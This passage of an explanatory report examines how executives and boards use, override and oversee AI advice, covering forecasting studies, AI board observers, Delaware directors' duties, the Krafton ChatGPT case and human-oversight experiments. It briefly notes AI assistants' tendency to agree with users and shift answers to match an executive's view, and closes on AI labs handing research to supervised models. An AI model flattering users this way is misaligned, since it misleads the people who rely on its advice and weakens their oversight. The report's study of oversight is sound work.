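where σ_ε is the typical size of the system's errors, σ_η is the typical size of her changes, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The correlation has to be negative because a useful change goes down when the forecast is too high and up when it is too low. Suppose the AI's sales forecasts are typically off by 10,000 sensors. If the chief executive typically moves them by 4,000, a correlation stronger than −0.2 is enough. If she moves them by 10,000, she needs one stronger than −0.5. An executive with a little private information can therefore improve a forecast by adjusting it slightly and ruin it by adjusting it boldly.

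An executive can also give a modern assistant the missing fact. If the recommendation changes once she includes the customer's refusal, she may have no reason to overrule it. She should leave out her own view, since the assistant may otherwise change its answer just to match it.

### Why successful overrides alone teach nothing

People in a company remember the chief executive who ignored the forecast and was right. Suppose the pump maker's managers override 50 forecasts of spare-parts sales, and their figures are closer to actual sales than the system's in 20 cases and further away in 30. A file of the 20 successes would look like proof of good judgement, even though managers who changed the forecasts at random could have filled a similar one.

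The company needs to record all 50 changes before the results are known, with the system's figure, the manager's figure and the reason for each. Manning's *Judgmental forecasting*, a chapter for demand planners, says that tracking the value such changes add is the cornerstone of any process that uses them. Counting the good and bad changes is not enough, because some affect the error more than others. If the 20 good changes each reduced the error by 500 units and the 30 bad ones each added 100, the managers reduced the total error by 7,000 units, even though most of their changes made the forecasts worse. Recording the reasons could show, for example, that changes based on customer calls helped and changes based on a feeling did not.

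An override that stops something from happening, such as rejecting an acquisition the AI recommended, is harder to score. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved this by following applicants whom managers had first passed over and later hired. The pump maker could similarly track a target that a rival buys instead, although the target might have fared differently under the pump maker's management.

### From routine decisions to strategic ones

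In some respects, executives should have better grounds for overriding AI advice than the people in these field studies, who were hiring for simple jobs, stocking spare parts and judging small loans. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private impressions may be more useful when the work is complex, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that the measurable facts did not contain. A new sensor business also resembles a growing product more than an established one, because a system has little past data to learn from.

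Other differences put executives at a disadvantage. Merchants learn within months whether a part sold, while a chief executive may wait years for a result. She is also more likely to be attached to a project she proposed, and fewer people can stop her. Even where results arrive quickly, organisations tend to allow too much judgement. *Against Your Better Judgment*, which surveyed 149 forecasters and examined four organisations in depth, found that many would forecast more accurately if they limited judgemental adjustments.

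The 5.77 per cent loss and the 6 to 7 per cent shorter stays are therefore a poor guide to the cost of overriding AI on an acquisition. In both studies, the researchers could compare overrides with results across many similar decisions. Nobody yet has a comparable record for strategic advice, so an executive who rejects a recommendation often cannot know whether the AI's judgement is better than her own.

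## Boards, directors' duties and responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

The pump maker's chief executive can recommend the sensor project, but the board of directors, which shareholders elect to oversee the company, usually has to approve a commitment of that size. Most directors of large companies are non-executive, meaning they don't work in the business. They meet a few times a year and depend heavily on papers that management writes. AI can therefore influence the decision both when management prepares its proposal and when the directors consider it.

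### AI before and during the meeting

Directors who use AI mostly do so alone, before board meetings. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that researchers at the business school INSEAD spoke with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads between June and September 2024, and very few had made AI part of their board work. One who had, a Swiss chair, puts his board papers into ChatGPT to get questions and options for discussion. Capgemini Research Institute describes a Danish director with seats on five boards who uses AI to structure management's presentations and find benchmarks, and is now better prepared with less work. Tracey Franklin, an executive at the drug company Moderna, has given an AI assistant personality profiles of her fellow executives to rehearse how they might react to a recommendation.

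Preparing with AI helps a busy director question management, but it doesn't make her independent of management. One chair asked the INSEAD researchers how AI could make directors more independent if it learned only from management's data. The researchers describe a board that approved a health and safety plan based on surveys that covered the company's employees but not its contractors. Accidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites. Even an accurate AI summary of those surveys would have left out the contractors.

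Directors may also become less independent of one another. If five directors put the same sensor proposal into the same assistant, they may all arrive with the same three questions and take the overlap as a sign that these are the questions that matter. In Confluent's survey, most leaders said AI had made decisions less collaborative, and preparing privately with AI could unintentionally contribute to this.

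Executives use AI less in meetings than in their individual work. Fifty-eight per cent of those Capgemini surveyed see a significant gap between what AI could do in group settings and how they use it there, compared with 28 per cent for their individual use. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) describes a trial with an executive team that was deciding whether to turn its Austrian factories into a logistics hub. The researchers gave ChatGPT the team's agenda and asked it which questions and issues to discuss, then showed the team the answers as each item came up. For the outsourcing decision, they also asked for arguments on both sides. Everyone saw the same output at the same time, so anyone could object to it, which is impossible when a colleague has consulted an assistant alone before the meeting.

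Other boards use AI after they have reached a view. A Dutch chair asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth again. An Austrian chair had a language model simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. His company's managers now routinely include scenarios in their proposals, which may be more useful than the original simulation.

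Some of the benefit credited to AI comes from keeping better records. Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* reports a talk by a speaker named Hutcheson about a board that reviewed its past decade before AI began attending its meetings. Revenue forecasts had been 12 per cent too high on average, but cost forecasts had not been too high. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them. Hutcheson said the board needed only traceability to find this, not artificial intelligence. This is one speaker's account of one board, but the point holds for any company that keeps its old forecasts.

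### AI members of boards and committees

A few organisations have given an AI system a title. In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made a system called Aiden Insight an observer on its board. IHC listed Aiden's tasks as data analysis, risk assessment, strategic planning support, innovation tracking and compliance monitoring. Aiden has no vote, but the company records its contributions in the minutes. IHC (2025) said that Aiden had significantly enhanced the board's decision-making, but the company was assessing its own project. INSEAD Knowledge notes that such systems handle nuance poorly, cannot argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious debates. The last weakness makes them of little use in contentious decisions, when boards most need help.

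MGX, another investment company, introduced a voice-enabled board observer called Ain in 2025. General Atlantic uses its system, Ada, on its investing committee rather than its board. In Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025), chief executive Bill Ford described Ada as a private language model built on 45 years of the firm's investment memos, deals and results. According to Capgemini Research Institute, he says Ada lacks human perspective but can imagine it voting within ten years. Ada still had no vote in July 2026, according to Axios' *New VC job* (2026), which also reports that QuantumLight Capital leaves final investment decisions entirely to AI.

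Sources disagree about whether Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm, gave an algorithm a vote in 2014. INSEAD Knowledge writes that the algorithm had full voting power over investments, but *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) says the algorithm, Vital, was a non-voting member because Hong Kong company law did not allow anything else. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed a system called SKAI as a voting director. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, would not permit this because its corporation law requires every director to be a natural person.

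### Why agreement does not show that an adviser is useful

Ada's 80 to 90 per cent agreement with the committee does not by itself show that Ada gives good advice, because an adviser that knew nothing could match that rate. If the committee approves 85 of every 100 deals that reach it, an adviser that always recommended approval would agree with it 85 per cent of the time.

Ada is presumably better than a system that approves everything, but it has learned from General Atlantic's own history. If the firm has always favored a certain kind of founder too much, its memos will reflect that preference, and a system built on them may have the same bias. Ada and the firm would then agree often because they make the same mistakes.

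Only the disagreements can show whether following the adviser would improve decisions. Suppose Ada and the committee agree on 85 deals out of 100, and that each deal has a right answer. If Ada is right on 10 of the 15 disagreements, following it every time would produce five more good decisions than following the committee. If it is right on only five, following it would produce five fewer, even though the rate of agreement is still 85 per cent.

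Even the disagreements take a long time to show whether Ada or the committee has better judgement. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 about 30 per cent of the time, so the firm would need many more than 15 disagreements, and the result of each may take years to arrive. The committee would also have to vote before seeing Ada's view, because otherwise some disagreements would be hidden by members deferring to it.

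In the INSEAD conversations, a Finnish chair described asking ChatGPT to review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations matched the board's, and the board became more confident in both its strategy and the AI. This agreement could mislead, because ChatGPT had been given the board's own conclusions and AI assistants tend to agree with their users. The Dutch chair learned more from the one conclusion that Claude did not confirm.

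### Testing a board made of chatbots

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment comparing boards of human executives with a simulated board of several AI agents, which debated the same business case under standard board procedures. According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), six human boards and one AI board each had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, participation and the chair's performance.

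The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors said the human boards "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy" and had barely engaged with the papers. The AI board cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them and set out next steps. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal side of governance.

This is decent evidence that a simulated board can read the papers and hold an orderly discussion, which many real boards apparently don't do, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the board's decisions. The case had no outcome, so nobody can know which board chose the better strategy, and "decision quality" meant how good the decision looked to an assessor. Several criteria also favour software, because chatbots that take turns will score well on participation and always read the papers beforehand.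 There was only one AI board, so we cannot tell how much a second run would have differed. Even if it were only as good as the other six boards, it would have had a one-in-seven chance of coming top on any one criterion.

Shekshnia and Yakubovich recommend simulated boards as a planning tool with which management can rehearse discussions and find its blind spots. They don't propose replacing directors, and Yakubovich told Stern that he doesn't see when anyone will be sure AI can act without major mistakes. The article opens with a poll in which 94 per cent of 500 chief executives said AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors, but a chief executive with nine excellent directors and one who is unprepared could answer yes.

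### What directors owe in Delaware

If a company's sensors fail, shareholders may ask whether its directors met their duty of care to the company. Under Delaware law, this duty requires directors to inform themselves of the important information reasonably available before they decide. A court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent, which is much worse than being careless.

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, for instance by proving a conflict of interest, the court will not second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. The rule concerns how the directors decided, so they would not breach their duty merely because they followed AI advice that proved wrong or rejected advice that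 proved right.

Directors can still get the process badly wrong. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation, without a valuation study. A board could make a similar mistake today by approving an acquisition after reading an AI summary, without asking where the price came from. Delaware has since let companies shield directors from paying damages for breaches of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, so few directors would lose their own money for such a mistake.

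Directors cannot investigate everything themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers, employees and committees, or on any other person whom they reasonably believe to be an expert in the matter and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person or a committee, so its output fits this wording poorly when no one presents it, although a lawyer could try to argue that a report from the company's own system is a company record.

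Directors are in a better position if a person takes responsibility for the analysis. When the finance chief presents a forecast that she made with AI and adopts it as her own, the directors are relying on her, as they always have. She needs to have examined it, though, because directors cannot claim to have relied in good faith on a report they had reason to doubt. If a court did treat an AI system as an expert, the board would have to show that the company had chosen it carefully, which would be far easier for seal forecasts than for the sensor project.

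Directors must also oversee the company between decisions. They breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or set one up and consciously ignore it. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's guide, says courts have increasingly applied the duty to technology, and expects them to apply it to AI where AI is critical to the business. It cites a 2021 decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that corporate governance must evolve to address cybersecurity risks. But the court dismissed the claims against the directors, and the standard remains hard for shareholders to meet.

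None of these duties falls on the AI. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance points out that non-voting systems such as Aiden are not bound by a director's duties to the company. Giving such a system a vote would change little in practice, because it has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose. If SKAI voted for a disastrous investment, people would have to answer for appointing it and going along with it.

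### Krafton and Unknown Worlds

One court has examined in detail what a chief executive did with a chatbot's advice. In October 2021, the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to pay an "earnout" of $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million, which would be due at about $150 million in revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including when to launch games. Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

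By May 2025, *Subnautica 2* was nearly ready for early access, in which players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge reconstructed what followed from internal messages and testimony (Will, 2026).

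Kim began to consider firing the three executives. On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing them would probably not cancel the earnout and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, whose answer was also that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and both assessments were correct.

Kim kept consulting ChatGPT and, at its suggestion, formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, the chatbot advised Krafton to present the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust, secure the rights to publish the game, prepare legal materials, and combine hard tactics with soft ones. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites without the studio's involvement, and blocked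 the studio from publishing the game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. On 1 July it fired all three executives, saying that they planned to release the game too early.

In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and that the new reasons it gave in court for the dismissals were pretexts. She restored Gill as chief executive with control over the launch, and extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for the time he had lost. She left the question of money for a second trial, but that trial never happened, and Krafton settled with the studio's leaders by 1 July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). PCGamesN's *Krafton agrees to pay bonuses to Subnautica 2 devs* (2026) adds that every employee will receive a bonus and that Gill is leaving.

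The case was a contract dispute, and the ruling did not prohibit taking advice from AI. Krafton would have broken the contract even if Kim had got the same plan from a consultant or devised it himself. Will did not decide whether a director may rely on AI as an expert. Her opinion also does not show that ChatGPT caused the takeover, since Kim was already thinking about dismissals when he consulted it.

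The case illustrates how little good advice protects someone who can keep changing the question. ChatGPT gave a discouraging answer when asked whether Krafton could escape the payment, but supplied a plan when asked how to proceed without a deal. Park could remember her earlier warning and had some reason to repeat it, and a colleague can also refuse to help.

It also shows that conversations with an assistant can become evidence. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs, but he had passed the chatbot's answers to colleagues, whose messages survived. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, warns that an executive's direct use of AI may not be privileged (protected from disclosure to the other side) if it doesn't involve legal advice from a lawyer. Some boards have similar worries about records of their meetings. Megan Pantelides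 of the consultancy Board Intelligence told Stern that recording every remark could have consequences if investors sued. But a record can also help directors, since it may be the best proof that they asked hard questions.

### Laws that require a person to decide

Some laws do require human involvement, but mostly to protect individuals from decisions made about them. The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used to hire, promote or dismiss workers and to judge whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

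The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In the United States, California adopted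 a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone.

Most strategic decisions fall outside all of these rules because they aren't about an identifiable person's job or loan. This is true whether the pump maker funds the sensors, buys a competitor or enters Brazil. The rules may still apply to how a decision is carried out. If the board follows an AI recommendation to close a factory, and managers then use another AI system to choose which 60 of its 200 workers to keep, the rules cover the managers' choice but not the board's decision.

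A rule against deciding by AI alone would rarely apply to a hybrid decision, because a person already makes the final choice. Whether required human review achieves anything is a separate question.

### Who is accountable inside the company

Company law makes the board responsible for the company as a whole, but it does not settle which executive has to explain a failed decision. In its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked 204 American business leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue who is accountable for decisions that AI informs or carries out.

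| Who is accountable | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A named top executive, such as the chief information, AI or operating officer | 34% |
| The chief executive or executive committee | 32% |
| The head of a business unit | 14% |
| A central AI governance or risk committee | 10% |

KPMG's figures show that different companies give different answers about who is responsible, which doesn't quite support its conclusion that companies typically share responsibility among the chief executive, executive committees and other top executives. A company that names its operating chief may be holding that person solely responsible. The second row also combines one person with a whole committee, so it mixes sole and shared responsibility. With 204 respondents, the two-point gap between the top two answers is too small to be meaningful.

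In the same survey, 67 per cent of leaders agreed that their chief executive actively owns AI as a strategic priority, with clear accountability for results. This is compatible with the 32 per cent, because a chief executive can own the AI strategy while somebody else answers for a particular acquisition. But each could then think the other is responsible.

Critics of shared accountability say that making everyone responsible leaves nobody responsible, which political philosophers call the problem of many hands. Suppose the sensors fail because customers refuse to share data from their factories. The strategy director relied on an AI assistant's market brief, the finance chief relied on the brief for her forecast, the chief executive relied on the finance chief, and the board relied on the chief executive. Each can truthfully say they did their own part with reasonable care, even though none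 of them phoned a customer. Using AI makes such a chain of reliance longer, and nobody can discipline the AI.

It may also make people more comfortable using the chain to avoid responsibility. The evidence for such risk shift is mixed, though, and managers in the walking-frame experiment mostly shifted blame onto human advisers. A governance committee that has approved the AI system may protect managers from blame better than the system itself, because superiors can blame the committee's members.

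Boards share responsibility by design, because several people are more likely to notice a mistake than one, and each director still answers for her own conduct. Problems arise when sharing a decision also means sharing the duty to explain it. A company can avoid this by letting the committee decide but requiring one named person to explain, before the vote and again three years later, the reasons for following or rejecting the AI's recommendation.

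It matters which person is accountable. Many of KPMG's respondents named a top executive, and KPMG's examples included the chief information officer and the chief AI officer. Such an executive can answer for whether the system works, but she is badly placed to judge whether pump customers will share their data. If she is accountable, the sales chief has less reason to question the forecast, although he is the most likely to know if it is wrong.

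## Keeping human control over consequential decisions

A signature shows who approved a decision, but not whether that person could have discovered it was a mistake. Suppose the pump maker's strategy director sends the chief executive an AI-written case for buying a software company for $40 million. The case arrives at six in the evening, the seller wants an answer by morning, and every figure comes from one AI assistant. She has the authority to refuse, but no time to examine the case and no independent information to check it against.

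She may also lack the competence to recognise an absurd price for a software company. If her bonus depends on completing an acquisition this year, she probably won't look very hard for a reason to object.

### What effective oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effective oversight using similar requirements. A person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the consequences. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in. Self-control is the ability to act on one's own judgement and stay focused on the task. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

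Each condition is necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. The chief executive has complete causal power over the $40 million purchase but almost no epistemic access. An analyst who has found a flaw in the valuation but cannot get anyone to delay the signing has the opposite problem. How much of each condition is enough depends on the context. A quick look might be effective oversight for an order of seals but useless for an acquisition.

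This is an argument about what "effective" means, not a finding about which overseers catch errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the definition to the design of oversight jobs and suggests that people who find the role motivating are more likely to have the right intentions. That could matter a good deal, because reading hundreds of recommendations that are nearly all fine is dull, and a bored reviewer may stop reading them properly.

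### When review makes decisions worse

A conscientious reviewer can still introduce more errors than he catches. Suppose an AI system recommends giving credit to 1,000 of the pump maker's customers, and 50 of them will not pay. An employee reviews every recommendation and catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, but he also rejects 5 per cent of the 950 right ones. He prevents 15 errors and adds about 48 (0.05 × 950 = 47.5), so the share of correct decisions falls from 95 per cent to just under 92 per cent.

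Before counting the reviewer's salary, the review saves money only if a missed error costs more than about 3.2 times (47.5 / 15) as much as a wrongful rejection. If a customer who doesn't pay costs the company $10,000 and turning away a good customer costs $1,500 in lost profit, the review saves $150,000 and loses about $71,000. If turning away a good customer costs $4,000 instead, the review still saves $150,000 but loses $190,000, and the company would do better without it.

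The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Situation | Errors stopped | Right recommendations rejected | How many times costlier a missed error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30% | 15 | 47.5 | 3.2 |
| The reviewer catches 60% instead | 30 | 47.5 | 1.6 |
| The AI improves, so only 10 of 1,000 are wrong | 3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
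| The reviewer sees only the 200 riskiest cases, 40 of them wrong | 12 | 8 | 0.7 |

As the AI improves, reviewing every case becomes harder to justify, even if the reviewer is as good at his job as before. Sending him only the riskiest cases helps more than doubling his skill. He misses three errors he would otherwise have caught, but avoids turning away about 40 good customers. This works only if the company can tell which cases are risky, and here a fifth of the cases contain four-fifths of the errors.

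For a strategic decision, a missed error can do far more than three times the harm of a wrongful rejection. A bad acquisition may cripple the pump maker, while passing on a good one usually leaves it as it was. So even a weak reviewer could be worth having. But the company does not know how often the AI is wrong about acquisitions, or how often its executives would notice. And executives who reject a bad recommendation might choose something worse.

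### Experiments on human oversight

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a flawed AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

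A third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women over men. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They took on some of this bias even though neither AI had much influence on individual choices. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

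The groups with AI earned no more than the group without it, although most participants would have earned more by following either AI system every time.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, though the way they paid participants weakens that conclusion a little. In the researchers' checks, the generic AI, which discriminated, predicted performance correctly about 91 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair one. A professional whose pay depended on performance therefore had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory system. She knew about the flaw and could reject the advice, but had little reason to do so. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An executive who doubts a recommendation to close a factory, but whose bonus depends on this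 year's profit, is in a similar position.

Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, Joint Research Centre, 2025) recommends providing both as part of a wider system of oversight. The experiment didn't test whether that would help.

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He thinks the rules do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the official who approves its output, and avoid answering for the results.

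Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public's representatives would then have to approve. In a company, management could make that case to the board before letting AI prepare acquisition papers.

The demand for evidence suits loans and benefit claims, where an agency can test its reviewers on hundreds of similar cases. A company cannot do that for acquisitions, so a strict version of Green's rule would keep AI out of strategic decisions. The pump maker could run a smaller test, such as planting ten known mistakes in old board papers and counting how many each director finds. That would give it a rough estimate of how often each director catches mistakes, but only for the kinds it planted.

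### Meissner and Keding's remedies

ESCP Business School reports that Meissner and Keding recommend three remedies for the errors they associate with sceptics and delegators. The first is to teach executives which biases about AI come with their decision-making style. The second is to stress that executives keep final authority, while explaining the AI's potential benefits and the data and parameters behind its advice. The third is to have teams make decisions, so that cautious and bold members balance each other, and to treat the AI as something like an extra team member rather than an unquestionable authority.

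Their vignette experiment did not test these remedies, and later studies give reasons to doubt parts of them. Information alone may change little. In the experiment on guessing ages from photographs, telling people how accurate the AI was barely affected how they used its advice. Explaining a recommendation may persuade sceptics who reject AI as a black box, but in the hiring experiment, showing people the AI's reasoning made them more inclined to agree with an AI that lacked information they had.

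The evidence for deciding in teams is stronger, since talking to peers made executives' Nvidia forecasts less optimistic. But presenting the AI as a team member might encourage the risk shift that Meissner and Keding want to prevent. In the walking-frame experiment, managers who could blame the AI stayed closer to its forecast if they felt comfortable interacting with it.

### Choosing which decisions to review

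Deloitte advises companies to sort decisions into types in advance and settle who owns each type, what data it needs and how quickly to make it. Its example is Amazon's distinction between "one-way door" decisions, which are difficult or impossible to reverse, and "two-way door" decisions, which are easy to reverse. The pump maker might let an AI system set a trial discount in one region, since the company can withdraw the discount next month, and reserve slow human review for decisions such as closing a factory.

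The credit example shows why sorting could help, but nobody seems to have tested whether companies that sort their decisions this way make better decisions. Deloitte says organisations with disciplined decision-making outperform their peers, but its model of good decision practice, which comes from a 2023 survey of 574 leaders, predicts self-reported performance.

Reversibility is also easy to misjudge. The pump maker might treat its choice of a sensor data supplier as reversible, then find three years later that every maintenance contract depends on that supplier. People also won't sort a decision they didn't notice making, such as the three-year cut-off in an AI-written brief. Regular reviews of the categories should catch some of these cases. Deloitte reports that the software company Atlassian keeps revisiting which tasks it leaves to AI and which need a person.

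### Getting a view that the AI has not shaped

The easiest measure is for an executive to write down her own view before she sees the AI's. For the software company, she might write that she would pay up to $30 million, mainly for the engineers, and that she sees a 55 per cent chance that the purchase will succeed. Anyone can then see how much the AI changed her view. She has to do this before reading either the brief or the recommendation, since the AI may have written both.

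Recording her own view first will not by itself make an executive use AI advice well. In the Nvidia experiment, executives made a private forecast first and still became more optimistic with ChatGPT. In the other experiment, people guessing ages made a first estimate and still gave good advice too little weight. Neither experiment included a group that skipped the first estimate, so making one may still help somewhat.

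Asking the AI for the case against a proposal, as Romasanta and colleagues suggest, also takes little effort. But a capable assistant can easily list five true objections even to a good project, or five true arguments for a bad one. In the experiment with Kickstarter pitches, a chatbot's pros and cons did not clearly improve people's choices.

It is more useful to ask what the company would see if the proposal were a mistake. For the sensors, one sign would be customers refusing to share data from their factories. The head of sales can phone ten customers to check this without relying on the assistant.

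Alternatively, the company can ask an uninvolved colleague to challenge the proposal. The best evidence for this is the study in which tiebreakers who had not seen the AI's answer improved accuracy. However, those cases were quick classifications and involved none of the politics of an acquisition.

Deloitte quotes a leader who said the real question about AI at work is "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?" For the software purchase, the head of the pump maker's service division would be a better challenger than a new analyst. Neither gains from the deal, but the division head knows the customers, while the analyst knows little about the business and needs the chief executive's approval to get promoted. The division head should see the evidence but not the AI's recommendation, and he needs the right to delay the vote.

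### Rules for overriding the AI

Some companies set limits in advance, and a person steps in when the AI's output crosses one. KPMG asked its 204 American business leaders what triggers a decision to override AI, and separately asked 100 leaders in the technology industry the same question. The answers below are in order of size, as in the charts. The percentages add up to well over 100, so leaders could evidently pick several answers.

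| What triggers an override | All industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| The output conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements | 47% | 51% |
| Confidence or quality scores fall below limits | 43% | 45% |
| No formal criteria, decided case by case | 33% | 23% |
| Business judgement differs from the AI's recommendation | 29% | 29% |
| The output exceeds predefined risk thresholds | 29% | 40% |

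Technology companies appear to rely more on fixed thresholds and less on case-by-case decisions, but the samples are so small that either difference could be due to chance.

The most common triggers would seldom stop a bad strategic decision. Entering Brazil, for example, is legal, and a chat assistant's recommendation to do so usually comes without a tested confidence score. Executives would have to rely on their own judgement, which only 29 per cent of leaders named as a trigger. This doesn't prove that the others defer to AI when they disagree with it, because the question covered every kind of AI output and many leaders were probably thinking of routine work such as invoices or customer service.

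Many companies lack clear rules for human oversight of AI. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, 35 per cent said it was very clear where people are expected to override, review or correct AI. About a quarter said this was unclear or that their organisation had not addressed it. The leaders were judging their own companies, and the staff who would have to step in may find the rules less clear.

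Human oversight skills are another weak point. Fifty-two per cent of the American leaders said their main protection against the risks of AI agents over the next six to twelve months is a person who validates the output without overseeing each step. Yet 43 per cent of the leaders, and 67 per cent of the technology leaders, listed oversight skills among the biggest challenges in using agents.

None of these surveys covered whether the overrides led to better decisions. Since many overrides do harm, crossing a threshold should probably prompt a closer look rather than an automatic rejection. The pump maker could send a proposal back if its sales forecast is a third higher than any product has achieved, or if the assistant gives a different answer when asked again. Neither would mean the AI is wrong, and an executive with a good explanation could still go ahead.

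### Logging advice that was followed and advice that was rejected

Deloitte recommends logging all disagreements between people and AI. Such a log is a useful start, but it omits the errors that nobody caught. In the credit example, it would contain the 62 or 63 recommendations that the reviewer rejected, but not the 35 bad customers whom both he and the AI approved. Without those 35, the company cannot work out that he catches only 30 per cent of errors.

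The results of rejected advice are harder to get. The company never learns whether a customer it turned away would have paid, unless it gives credit to a few of them at random. It can't run the same test on acquisitions, because it can't buy a random selection of the companies it decided against.

For strategic decisions, the pump maker could log smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. Before approving the sensors, it might record the AI's forecast that eight of its 20 largest customers will join a trial by June, and the head of sales's forecast of three. Within a year or two, ten such predictions for each project would give the company some evidence of how accurate each forecaster is. They would not show whether the sensors were a good idea, because a company can predict every milestone correctly and still enter the wrong market.

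Little direct evidence shows that such records improve later strategic decisions, since the feedback in the puzzle experiments came within seconds. Logging may also lead executives to reject good advice for fear of looking dependent on AI, as the freelancers did. The company could reduce that risk by using the log only to assess forecasts and procedures, and telling executives so beforehand.

### AI laboratories

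Companies that develop AI are the hardest case, because few people can check the work they are delegating. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

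Both statements are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Both companies have reason to appear technically advanced and firmly in charge. The terms "leads" and "supervision" could apply whether a researcher questions every experiment or only reads a weekly summary.

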